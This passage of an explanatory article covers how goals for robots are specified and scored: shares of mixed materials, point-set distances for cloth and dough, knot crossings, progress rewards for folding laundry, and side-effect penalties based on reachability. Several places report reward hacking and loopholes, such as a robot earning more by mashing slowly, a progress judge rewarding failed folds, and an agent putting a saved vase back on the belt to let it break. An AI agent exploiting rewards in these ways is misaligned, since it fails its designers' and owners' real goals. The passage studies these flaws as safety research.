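- **New things:** If someone makes a new thing entirely from another person's material, ownership depends on whether the process can be reversed. A smith can melt a bronze vessel back into bronze, so the vessel belongs to whoever owned the bronze. Nobody can turn wine back into grapes, so the wine belongs to whoever made it.

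The rule for new things was a compromise between two rival schools of Roman jurists, one favouring the owner of the material and the other the maker.

When liquids belonging to different people mix, each owner's claim to a particular liquid becomes a claim to a share of the mixture. Suppose Ann's 300 litres of wine run into Ben's 200 litres. If their shares are proportional to the amounts they started with, Ann owns 60% of the mixture. If 100 litres then leak away, she is entitled to 240 of the remaining 400 litres, and nobody has to work out whose wine leaked.

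When two owners' grain is mixed without their consent, each still owns his individual grains, much as he would with Cartwright's quantities, but sorting the heap is impractical. If one owner keeps all of it, the *Institutes* therefore allow the other to claim an amount of grain, and let the judge take quality into account.

Quality can make a large difference. Suppose Ann had 300 kg of wheat worth 2 coins per kilogram and Ben had 200 kg worth 1 coin per kilogram. The mixture is worth 1.6 coins per kilogram on average. If Ann gets back 300 kg, her wheat is worth 480 coins instead of 600. To recover the full value, she needs 375 kg, which leaves Ben with 125 kg, worth the same 200 coins as before.

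A robot could follow the rule for liquids by changing its records when things mix. If Ann's 300 g of flour spills into Ben's 200 g, the robot replaces the entry "Ann's flour" with "60% of this heap". An order to bring Ann her flour then means bringing her 300 g of the mixture. The same rule would settle the earlier case of two lumps of dough that stuck together, since the robot could cut 300 g from the merged lump and deliver it.

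The approach works without tracing any material, but only if the owners would accept a share. Two patients can't each take half of a mixed blood sample. A share also doesn't help someone whose neighbour has spoiled their wine with vinegar. Roman law treated that as wrongful damage, and the neighbour had to pay for it. Before a robot pours anything, it needs to make a similar distinction between a mixture that can be shared and one that causes damage. If it mixes Ann's ordinary flour with Ben's gluten-free flour, recording a 40% share for Ben would hide that he can no longer eat any of it.

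## Cloth, rope and dough: goals stated as shapes

A shirt weighs the same folded or crumpled, so a robot can't use a goal stated as an amount to decide when to stop folding. The goal has to describe a shape. For a cup or a book, a robot usually needs only a *pose*, which is three numbers for position and three for orientation. These six numbers determine where every part of the cup is, because the parts can't move relative to each other.

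### What replaces a pose

The parts of a shirt can move relative to each other. *SoftMimicGen* (2026), which describes a way to generate training data for robots, points out that a coordinate frame fixed to a soft object may not be well defined. If the collar points north and the hem points east, the shirt as a whole doesn't face any one direction. *A Perspective on Open Challenges in Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) notes that a complete description of such an object's shape would need infinitely many numbers, so programs use approximations.

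| The goal is stated as | What it specifies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An image | What the camera should see at the end | Layers underneath |
| Keypoints | Where named places go, such as the collar and sleeve ends | Creases between those places |
| A mesh | Where each point of a connected net goes | Little, but it is hard to estimate |
| Particles | Where many separate points go | Which point is which, unless they carry labels |
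| A learned judge | A high score from a trained model | Whatever its training didn't cover |

A mesh comes closest to a full description, but according to *CLASP* (2025), which uses semantic keypoints instead, a robot struggles to estimate a mesh when the fabric is bunched up or partly hidden. Images are easier for a person to supply. In *Instant-Fold* (2026), the robot copies a fold from three or four photographs of someone doing it. For clay, another option is to divide space into small cubes and record which ones the clay fills, as in *Manipulating Elasto-Plastic Objects With 3D Occupancy and Learning-Based Predictive Control* (2025).

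### Two distances between sets of points

If the goal is a set of points *G*, the robot needs a measure of how far the current points *P* are from it. *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction* (2016) proposed two such measures for training networks that predict shapes, and robotics researchers now use both.

The **Chamfer distance** finds the nearest goal point to each current point, then the nearest current point to each goal point, and adds the two averages:

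CD(*P*, *G*) = (1/|*P*|) Σ_{*p*∈*P*} min_{*g*∈*G*} ‖*p* − *g*‖ + (1/|*G*|) Σ_{*g*∈*G*} min_{*p*∈*P*} ‖*p* − *g*‖

The **earth mover's distance** requires *P* and *G* to have the same number of points, *n*. It pairs each current point with a different goal point and uses the pairing φ that gives the shortest average distance:

EMD(*P*, *G*) = min_φ (1/*n*) Σ_{*p*∈*P*} ‖*p* − φ(*p*)‖

Definitions of the Chamfer distance vary. *Symmetry Matters* (2025) squares the distances, and *A Near-Linear Time Algorithm for the Chamfer Distance* (2023) measures in only one direction and sums the distances instead of averaging them.

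Suppose a baker wants two 200 g pieces of dough, and each point stands for 100 g of dough. The goal points lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11 cm. One robot makes pieces of the wrong size, and another makes them the correct size but puts both 1 cm too far right.

| Result | Points (cm) | Chamfer | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 g on the left, 100 g on the right | 0, 0.5, 1, 10.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
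| 200 g in each piece, 1 cm off | 1, 2, 11, 12 | 1 | 1 |

The first robot scores better on the Chamfer distance, because every point has a neighbour within half a centimetre. Several points can share one neighbour, so the 100 g on the wrong side barely affects the score. Under the earth mover's distance, the point at 1 cm must be paired with the goal at 10 cm, so the second robot scores better, and most bakers would probably prefer its result too.

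With these definitions, the Chamfer distance is at most twice the earth mover's distance, because a point's nearest neighbour is at least as close as its assigned partner. So a small earth mover's distance guarantees a small Chamfer distance. *Point-set Distances for Learning Representations of 3D Point Clouds* (2021) proves a bound of this kind and notes that the reverse doesn't hold.

The Chamfer distance remains popular because it is faster to compute and can compare sets of different sizes. It can also be the better choice when part of a shape might be in any of several places. *Fast Approximate ℓ_p Chamfer Distance via Lopsided Embeddings and Structured JL* (2026) notes that an average shape based on Chamfer distance can preserve those possible places, while one based on earth mover's distance can be badly distorted.

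### Cuts, merges and swaps

Both formulas use the best match among all the points, without using labels, so renumbering the points doesn't change the result. In Lin and colleagues' SoftGym, by contrast, the reward for laying a cloth flat compares each numbered particle with its own target position.

Without labels, it doesn't matter whether the dough is still one lump. Suppose the 500 g of torn dough is represented by five points and the tray is 50 cm away. Once 300 g has arrived, the average distance has fallen from 50 cm to about 20 cm, a 60% improvement. This fits reading "the dough" as an amount. Merging does no harm either, since the distance is still close to zero if two lumps stick together on the way and arrive in the right shape.

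The same tolerance can make a failure hard to detect. A loaf that a robot has sliced and pushed back together occupies almost the same points as a whole loaf, so a robot told to keep the loaf whole could slice it for almost no penalty. If the goal is plain dough on the left and chocolate dough on the right, and the robot swaps two pieces of the same shape, both distances are zero. The designer can fix the second problem by matching plain points only with plain goal points, and chocolate points only with chocolate ones. If the pieces are 10 cm apart, the earth mover's distance is then 10 cm.

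A shirt folded inside out is a harder case, because the fabric is all one material. Its outline matches that of a correctly folded shirt, and its points can lie in the same places. Labelled particles would reveal the mistake, because turning a shirt inside out produces its mirror image. If both shirts lie with the front panel facing up, the left sleeve of the inside-out one is where the right sleeve should be. A close-up image might also show the seams. Both methods give the robot some information about which part is which, though much less than a full history of the shirt would.

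### From SoftGym to planned cuts

SoftGym, from 2020, has a different measure for almost every task. To spread a cloth, the robot maximises the area the cloth covers when seen from above. To straighten a rope, it brings the distance between the ends up to the rope's full length, which works because only a straight rope can reach that far. Folding a cloth in half requires labels, because the reward depends on how close each particle is to its partner in the other half, with a penalty for dragging the cloth away. Shaping a rope into a letter uses a one-to-one matching, like the earth mover's distance.

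Programs that learned from camera images did far worse on most of these tasks than a planner given every particle's position and the simulator's physics. But more information didn't always help, since a learner given every particle's position did badly on every task. One given only the positions of the cloth's four corners learned to fold a flat cloth but not to spread a crumpled one, because those positions give little information about the creases between the corners.

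*Planning with Spatial and Temporal Abstraction from Point Clouds for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2022) introduced PASTA, a planner for dough that splits into several pieces, with the goal given as a set of points.

1. It groups nearby points into pieces and describes each piece by its shape and the position of its centre.
2. It considers sequences of skills, such as cutting, pushing and rolling. The designers specify how many pieces each skill takes in and produces, so a cut turns one piece into two.
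3. It discards sequences that end with the wrong number of pieces. If there is one lump and the goal has three pieces, the plan needs two cuts.
4. It chooses intermediate shapes that each skill can probably produce, and pairs the final pieces with the goal pieces so that the total predicted Chamfer distance is as small as possible.

The pieces have no names, so either half of a cut lump can fill either place in the goal. The same counting could also handle merges. Lin and colleagues mention parts that become one object during assembly, but the number of pieces only increases in their multi-piece tasks.

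In simulation, a trial succeeded if the earth mover's distance fell far enough. The real robot worked with play sand instead of dough, and its score was the share of the initial distance it removed, averaged over four runs. A person did the same tasks for comparison.

| Task | Success in simulation | Real robot | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the dough in two and rearrange the pieces | 80% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
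| Cut the dough, move a piece and roll it out | 100% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Cut off two pieces, move both and roll both out | 40% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

For the last two tasks, PASTA had trained only on single pieces. In simulation, a version that treated the whole scene as one cloud of points scored 60% on the first task but never succeeded at the other two. Grouping points into pieces therefore helps with planning even when the goal doesn't depend on which piece is which. On the real robot, hand-written controllers carried out the plans, so those scores measure the planner more than the skills.

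### Knots

Comparing sets of points is a poor way to tell whether a rope is knotted. Suppose 100 points mark a rope 1 m long and 1 cm thick, tied in a simple overhand knot. Swapping which strand is on top at one of the knot's three crossings might move four points by 1 cm, so the earth mover's distance between the old and new shapes is at most 0.04 cm. But the rope is no longer knotted, and it comes undone when someone pulls the ends. Sliding the knotted rope 20 cm along the table gives a distance of up to 20 cm, although the knot is unchanged.

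The goal can instead be how the rope crosses itself. *Learning Topological Motion Primitives for Knot Planning* (2020) had a robot plan towards such a goal. *TWISTED-RL* (Freund, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) lists three facts about each crossing: which two segments meet, which one is on top, and the crossing's *sign*, which is the direction in which one segment crosses the other. Many shapes share the same list. *Knot So Simple* (2025) uses a similar code for its goals but doesn't show it to the agent, which sees only an example knot beside the one it has to change.

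TWISTED-RL first searches for a route from an uncrossed rope to the goal list, using three moves. One twists the rope into a loop, which adds a crossing. Another lays one segment over a second, which adds two crossings of opposite sign. The third passes an end of the rope over or under another segment. A learned policy then carries out each move by grabbing, lifting and lowering the rope, several times if necessary. It earns 1 if the crossings change as planned and loses 1 if they change in any other way. It gets 0 while they stay the same, so it can nudge the rope into a better position without penalty.

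There is one possible list for a rope with no crossings, four with one crossing, and hundreds with three. On a varied set of 30 three-crossing goals, the best version succeeded in 61% of attempts, while its predecessor, TWISTED, never succeeded. On ten four-crossing goals, the two succeeded in 26% and 10% of attempts, respectively. These results come from simulations in which a free-floating gripper handles the rope and the program has the rope's exact position.

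Real robots can also tie knots. The robot in *RoboHitch* (2026) tied hitches in 42 of 50 trials with the rope it had trained on, but in none of five with a stiff polypropylene rope, which sprang back out of shape. In *Autonomously Unweaving Multiple Cables Using Visual Feedback* (2025), a robot separated tangled cables and shoelaces in 84% of trials. The success rate fell to 65% with three cables and five crossings.

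A list of crossings doesn't specify how tight the knot is, how much rope is left at each end, or when the knot has to exist. *Learning Dynamic Rope Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control* (2026), in which a robot ties a knot by whipping a hanging rope, counts a knot that forms and comes undone in mid-air as a failure.

*RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for robots, adds several conditions to the rule for untying a knot. Seen from above, the rope must have no crossings, and segments that aren't neighbours must be at least one rope's width apart. The rope must also be at rest on the table, with the gripper clear of it. The rule for threading a rope through holes requires the rope to be intact. Untying would need that condition too if the robot had a knife, because the robot could remove the crossings by cutting the rope at each one and spreading out the pieces.

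### Scoring how much has changed

For mashed banana or buttered toast, the exact final shape matters less than whether the whole thing has changed. Mandikal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Mash, Spread, Slice! Learning to Manipulate Object States via Visual Spatial Progress*, present SPARTA, a system that rewards a robot for the share of an object it has transformed. A segmentation program outlines the object in a camera image, and the language model GPT-4o labels regions inside the outline as changed or unchanged. A mask tracker then follows the changed regions from frame to frame. The main reward at each step is:

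reward = newly changed area ÷ area that was still unchanged before the step

The robot gets an extra reward of 1 when over 95% of the object has changed. The reward doesn't refer to particular pieces, so it is still well defined after a cucumber is cut into 30 slices.

One version of SPARTA learns by trial and error in 1.5 to 3 hours on a real robot. A simpler version always moves towards the most unchanged area nearby. The table gives the range of average coverage across the foods in each task.

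| Method | Spreading | Slicing | Mashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTA, learned | 42–63% | 67–78% | 62–77% |
| SPARTA, simple rule | 39–66% | 60–63% | 69–75% |
| Random movements | 23–42% | 13–15% | 14–23% |
| Reward only if GPT-4o says the task is complete | 7–14% | 8–9% | 8–18% |

The last method asks GPT-4o a question such as whether ketchup fully coats the bread. It did worse than moving at random, probably because an agent early in training almost never finishes the task and so gets almost no reward to learn from. Measuring partial progress solves that problem, but average coverage with SPARTA was still well below the 95% that counts as finished.

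The formula can also reward slow mashing more than fast mashing. A robot that mashed a whole banana in one press would earn 1, plus 1 for finishing. A robot that mashed half of what was left each time would pass 95% on the fifth press and earn 0.5 per press, or 2.5 in total, plus the same bonus. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Mandikal and colleagues used, the slow robot still scores higher, by about 3.1 to 2. In practice, one press covers only part of the food, so there is little room to exploit this. A more practical concern is that a camera above the bowl can't see lumps under a smooth layer of purée.

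### Robots that fold laundry

The company Physical Intelligence trained a general robot model, π0.7, on many tasks and many kinds of robot. It can take its goals as pictures as well as words (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). A second model uses the current view and the next instruction to generate images of what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later, and it makes new images at least every four seconds. When the robot is folding a shirt, the second model works from the current view of that shirt, so nobody needs a photograph of it already folded.

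The researchers tested π0.7 on a large two-armed robot for which they had collected no laundry-folding data. It folded a T-shirt successfully in 80% of trials. Ten experienced human operators, controlling that robot for this task for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. A trial could earn one point for each of three folds if the edge was within 5 inches (about 13 cm) of the intended line, and up to three more for how the final shirt compared with a chart. Only a full score of 6 counted as success, so what counted as "folded" depended largely on the chart.

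Other systems have since moved into homes and laundries. *FoldBack* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that detects a missed grasp, backs up and tries again. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) covers Helix 2.5, a model for humanoid robots from the company Figure, and *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) covers Memo, a household robot from the company Sunday. *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* (Nikitas, 2026) reports on a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics that folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without human help.

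| System | What it handled | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | T-shirts, on a robot new to folding | Trials with a full score | 80% |
| FoldBack | 33 garments of six types | Successful folds | 75.2% |
| Helix 2.5 | Tidying, beds and towels in 30 unfamiliar homes | Successful trials, out of 420 | 56% |
| Memo | 1,860 garments in 20 homes | Working time without remote control | 99.8% |
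| Gobano's robot | Towels in one laundry | Successful folds | 99.5% |

These figures don't form a ranking. Towels are simple rectangles, and a laundry varies less from day to day than 30 homes differ from one another. Memo's 99.8% isn't a success rate, because the robot could fold a shirt badly without anyone taking over.

FoldBack also reports how well the folded garment's outline matches the target. The average overlap, calculated the same way as VOST's mask score, was 0.837. A perfectly folded shirt 30 cm long would score about that if it lay 2.7 cm too far along its length. Some badly folded shirts in the right place would score the same, so we can't tell from the score alone whether a shirt was misfolded or misplaced.

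### Who decides that a shirt is folded

A person often makes the final decision about whether the goal has been met. In *FoldNet++* (2026), human experts judge whether a real T-shirt is as tidy as one in a picture. Human judgment works for a test, but a robot that learns from thousands of attempts needs an automatic check or labels that people have already supplied.

For π0.7, people rated recorded attempts from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the segments that contained mistakes. The model trained on good and bad attempts together with these labels. When the robot is running, its instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings could worsen a version trained without the labels, while the version trained with them kept improving. The robot also learns the raters' preferences, so if they gave top marks to shirts folded in thirds, it would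 tend to fold shirts that way, even for an owner whose drawer suits shirts folded in half.

A *progress judge* is a model that watches a video and estimates how much of a task is complete. *RARM* (2026) tests one on folding clothes. In one comparison, a robot gets a point whenever the judge's estimate reaches a new high, so unfolding and refolding the same sleeve earns nothing. But ten tiny increases earn more than one large one. A filter ignores low-confidence estimates, and without it, a failed fold earned about 1.89 times as much as a successful one. With the filter, practice with this judge helped a robot improve from 2 successful folds in 30 attempts to 25 in 30. Neither of the two other rewards in the comparison got it past 12.

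*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained only on successful demonstrations. The model predicts how the scene would change next if the task were going well, then scores the actual change by how closely it matches the prediction in direction and size. A robot therefore can't score well just by making the scene look different. Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced *reward hacking*, in which a robot gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

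General models can also judge success without special training. *TOPReward* (2026) used one to score 279 robot attempts, and a random success scored higher than a random failure 96.5% of the time. But even an accurate judge can reward many failures when the robot rarely succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good folds and 5% of bad ones, and the robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts. On average, the judge accepts 9.5 good folds and 4.5 bad ones, so about a third of the attempts it rewards are failures. If the accepted bad folds have something in common, such as a neat top layer over a crumpled sleeve, the robot may learn to produce more of them.

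A checklist can catch mistakes that an overall impression misses, but the points have to reflect what matters. In another π0.7 test, the robot receives an inside-out T-shirt. It earns one point for picking it up, three for turning the torso and both sleeves right side out, one for folding it compactly, and two for putting it on the pile in the correct corner. A robot that folds the shirt and puts it away still inside out gets 4 of the 7 points, as does one that turns it completely right side out but leaves it in a heap.

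## Reachability and reversibility as substitutes for preserving objects

A robot can shake out a badly folded shirt and try again, but it can't restore a vase that it drops and breaks. Some researchers have based safeguards on this difference. The robot checks whether it could still return to an earlier state of the world, or reach other states that it could reach before, instead of checking whether a particular object has survived. This seems to avoid having to decide what "the vase" refers to, because the calculation uses only states and the routes between them.

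### Getting back to the start

The idea came from research on exploration, in which an agent tries unfamiliar actions to learn what they do. Many exploration methods assumed that the agent could reach any state from any other, a property called *ergodicity*. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that most physical systems lack this property. A robot helicopter that crashes, for example, can't recover on its own.

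Moldovan and Abbeel proposed limiting the agent to *δ-safe* policies. If someone recalls the agent at a random moment, it must be able to return to its home state with a probability of at least δ. A way back must exist, and the agent must be able to find it. A robot that takes a table apart without noting where each screw went may fail this test, even though the table's designer could easily rebuild the table. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their method therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check.

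Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had an agent learn how to get back while it learned its task:

1. A *forward policy* proposes the next action.
2. A *reset policy*, trained to return to the start, comes with an estimate of how well a return would go after that action. In the simplest case this is the probability of success.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent drops the proposed action and the reset policy takes over.
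4. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person resets everything by hand.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulation where a robot pushes a puck, the method used half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward.

Even here, Eysenbach and colleagues had to define "back at the start". They rewarded the reset policy for reaching states that were likely at the beginning of an attempt, which for walking robots meant standing upright. The robot could stand somewhere slightly different, but the designers chose which differences to ignore.

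A test based only on whether the starting state is reachable also fails to discourage a household robot from doing further damage. Once the robot has broken one vase, it can't return to the starting state, so breaking another hundred makes the result no worse. A strict rule against actions that prevent this return would forbid useful ones, such as making an omelette.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, dealt with both problems by looking at every state the agent could reach, and by using a penalty instead of a prohibition. Their method starts from the *reachability* of a state *y* from a state *x*, which they define in two ways:

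- **Undiscounted:** *R*(*x*; *y*) is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from *x* to *y*.
- **Discounted:** *R*(*x*; *y*) is the highest expected value of γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is the discount factor.

Let *s* be the present state and *b* the baseline state with which the agent compares it. The older idea of getting back to one particular state becomes a penalty called *unreachability*:

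unreachability = 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*)

*Relative reachability* instead averages the losses over all the states in the model:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1 / number of states) × Σ_*y* max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

The agent then earns its ordinary reward minus β × *d*, where the designer chooses β. In the omelette case, a large reward for cooking can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the small gain from a slightly shorter walk across the room doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

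Because of the maximum with 0, making one state easier to reach doesn't offset making another harder to reach, so an agent can't make up for a broken vase by unlocking a cupboard. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version that uses absolute differences and so penalises gains in reachability as well as losses.

### Choosing a baseline

The penalty depends heavily on *b*. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines, the last of which Turner and colleagues had introduced.

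| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | Interference |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began | Offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had done nothing on its latest step | It can't reward an agent for cleaning up after itself |

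*Interference* is another name for clinginess, which whitelisting could also cause. Eating sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to take the sushi away from a person who is about to eat it.

*Offsetting* means undoing the effects of one's own work. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will fall off the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off the belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would now be broken, so the broken state has a reachability of 1 from the inaction baseline. From the present state, where the vase is safe, breaking it might take three steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the reachability is about 0.97, so the agent receives a small penalty for having saved the vase. To avoid further penalties, it can put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward and let it fall and break.

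The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, because the agent compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. But people sometimes want offsetting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans) gives an example from later work by Krakovna and colleagues. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the stepwise baseline takes future effects into account, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

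Lindner and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that offsetting is desirable when it reverses something that was only a means to the task, such as an open door, and undesirable when it reverses the point of the task, such as a vase saved from breaking. A program would need information about the task's purpose to apply this rule, and they conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

Doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent stops steering a car on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that spilling coffee inside the car counts as no damage when compared with a crash.

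### The sushi, the vase and the box

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of penalties and baselines in small grid worlds, with 20 runs for each. In the sushi world, the agent had to reach a goal without taking sushi off a belt. In the vase world, it had to take a vase off a belt and leave it off. In the box world, which came from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the shortest route irreversibly pushes a box into a corner. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour, and 0 meant the behaviour the test was designed to catch.

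| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Relative reachability, starting state | Fails by interfering | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction, discounted | Passes | Fails by offsetting | Passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction, undiscounted, losses only | Passes | Passes | Passes |
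| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline because the penalty had no effect on the agent's choices. The starting state became unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. Unreachability failed the box test because it penalised all irreversible pushes equally, whether or not the agent could still move the box afterwards.

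An agent with no penalty scored 0 in the box world, 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, so only the box test can show a penalty preventing much damage. The other two mostly check that the penalty doesn't itself cause bad behaviour, which is a useful test but an easier one to pass.

The researchers also chose the penalty weight β separately for each penalty and world, keeping whichever of eight values scored best on a measure hidden from the agent. The owner of a real vase can't tune a robot this way, because it would mean letting the robot break things. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the corresponding weight while the agent is running, but its penalty builds on attainable utility, a measure of how well an agent could do at other goals.

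The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid world. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states instead.

### Learning what can't be undone

An agent can also learn from experience which changes are irreversible. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to put pairs of events in chronological order. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls from a table is always on the table first and in pieces on the floor later. A ball bounces back up, so its high and low positions occur in either order. If the network assigns a very high probability to one event coming before another, the agent treats the change between them as irreversible.

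The agent can receive a penalty for irreversible actions or avoid them altogether. In one test, grass turned brown wherever the agent walked. The reward didn't depend on the grass, but an agent with the penalty kept to the path. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but about half the levels require at least one. An agent with the penalty solved nearly all the levels, so it could still make an irreversible move when it had to.

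Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a network to give each state a number that tends to rise as time passes. The training data came from an agent that moved at random through a 7-by-7 grid and broke any vase it walked into. The number stayed level while the agent moved around, but it jumped by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke, so the network had in effect learned to count broken vases, although it was given no definition of a vase.

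This result depends on whose behaviour the network learns from. Rahaman and colleagues mention kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In records of a kintsugi workshop, broken vases come first and whole ones later, so the number could go down when a vase breaks. When the researchers added a clock to the state, the network also relied on the clock, because its reading only goes up.

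*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) estimates reversibility more directly. After each action, the program records whether the agent returns to exactly the same state within *K* steps. It penalises actions that seldom lead to a return, and if an action is much worse than expected, it puts the agent back where it was. In a standard test where the agent walks along a cliff, the method reduced the number of falls by more than 99.8%. Most of the benefit came from putting the agent back, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot that has dropped a vase. Exact return is also a demanding test outside a grid world. If the state includes the time of day, for example, the agent never returns to exactly the same state within *K* steps, so every action looks irreversible.

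*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measured what happens to learning robots as mistakes become harder to undo. In one simulated task, a robot arm moved objects around a table. For robots that had to learn without outside resets, the share of attempts that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the targets got closer to the edge. With a shelf to catch falling objects, that share stayed at zero, even though objects left the table just as often.

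Their safety program could predict falls very accurately but rarely prevented them in the hardest versions of the task, because the arm couldn't get in front of a sliding cube. They also found a weakness in methods that learn the order of events. An object out of reach on the floor and an object resting safely on the table both look the same from one moment to the next, so the order of the images doesn't show which one is lost for good.

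To check such predictions, Shaik and Venkataraman save the state of the simulator and search for a way back to a state where the task can begin. A failed search doesn't prove that there is no way back, so some labels may be wrong. For soft materials, the check measures permanent strain instead. A wire counts as lost once it has bent too far to straighten, and a cloth once it has torn. Here the reachability test has become a test of the object's condition, much like the tests for "intact".

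### Two vases

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate relative reachability with a four-state example in which an agent can break either of two vases but can't repair them. The table uses undiscounted reachability and compares each state with the starting state, where both vases are intact. The penalty for one broken vase comes from the paper, and the penalty for two follows from the same formula.

| State | States the agent can still reach | States lost | Penalty |
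|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | All four | 0 | 0 |
| Vase 1 broken | Vase 1 broken; both broken | 2 | 1/2 |
| Both broken | Both broken | 3 | 3/4 |

So breaking a second vase increases the penalty, as it should, but by less than the first did, and the increases keep shrinking. If there are many vases, each broken one halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty for breaking *j* vases is 1 − 1/2^*j*. The tenth vase adds less than a thousandth, so a robot that has already broken nine has little reason to be careful with the next.

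These figures assume that the model distinguishes between the two vases. If it records only how many are broken, there are three states (none, one or two broken), and each break makes one of them unreachable. The penalty is then 1/3 for one broken vase and 2/3 for two. With ten vases, each break adds 1/11, including the tenth. This is closer to the equal jumps that Rahaman and colleagues found, and it seems a better way to score a shelf of identical vases.

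Counting vases is a worse way to score a shelf that contains one heirloom. In Krakovna and colleagues' model, a world where only vase 1 is broken has a penalty of 1/4 relative to a world where only vase 2 is broken, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only vase 2 is broken. In the model that counts vases, the two worlds are the same state, so the penalty is 0. The list of states determines whether one vase can substitute for another, even though the formula doesn't name any objects.

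### How many ways to be broken

The list of states also determines how finely the model describes damage. If a model of a single vase has two states, "intact" and "broken", the agent can reach both from the intact state but only one after the break, so the penalty is 1/2.

Now suppose the model distinguishes *n* arrangements of the shards on the floor, and the robot has a broom that can turn any arrangement into any other. From the intact state, the robot can reach all *n* + 1 states by breaking the vase and sweeping. After the break, it can reach every state except the intact one. The penalty is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero as the model becomes more detailed.

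A robot without a broom gets the opposite result. If it can choose where to drop the vase but can't move the shards afterwards, then after breaking the vase it can reach only one arrangement out of *n* + 1 states, so the penalty is *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Shard arrangements in the model | Penalty with a broom | Penalty without a broom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| 999 | 1/1,000 | 999/1,000 |

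The owner has lost the same vase in every row. If β is 100 and going around the vase takes 3 points' worth of effort, a robot with a broom takes the detour in the first row, where the penalty for breaking the vase is 50. In the last row the penalty is 0.1, so the robot knocks the vase over. Raising β would protect this vase, but it would also raise the penalty for everything the model describes in less detail.

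A designer could try to keep the model coarse. Lindner and colleagues cite earlier advice against describing states too finely when measuring an agent's impact. But they add that a more advanced system might perform better by changing its own description of the world, which would leave the designer with no control over the level of detail. In the vase example, an agent that learned to represent individual shards would have less reason to avoid breaking vases, even though nobody had changed its goal.

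### Buying another vase

Suppose the robot can buy an identical vase, and the states record whether a vase is on the shelf but not which one. After the original vase breaks, the robot can still reach the state "vase on the shelf" by buying a replacement. No state has become unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 0, even if the robot never buys one.

Discounting helps somewhat. If the model has two states, the shopping trip takes 50 steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability of "vase on the shelf" falls from 1 to about 0.61. The penalty is about 0.20, compared with 0.5 for a vase that nobody can replace. But that penalty reflects the length of the trip, so breaking an heirloom would incur only a small penalty in a house next to a shop that sells copies.

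To protect an heirloom vase, the model has to distinguish it from a replacement. With three states (the original on the shelf, no vase on the shelf, and a replacement on the shelf), breaking the original incurs a penalty of 1/3, and buying a replacement leaves the penalty unchanged as long as the robot could remove it again. For a drinking glass from a set of twelve, a model that doesn't distinguish originals from replacements is probably better. Someone has to decide which objects need the distinction, and reachability can't help with that decision because it is measured over states that have already been defined.

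### When close is good enough

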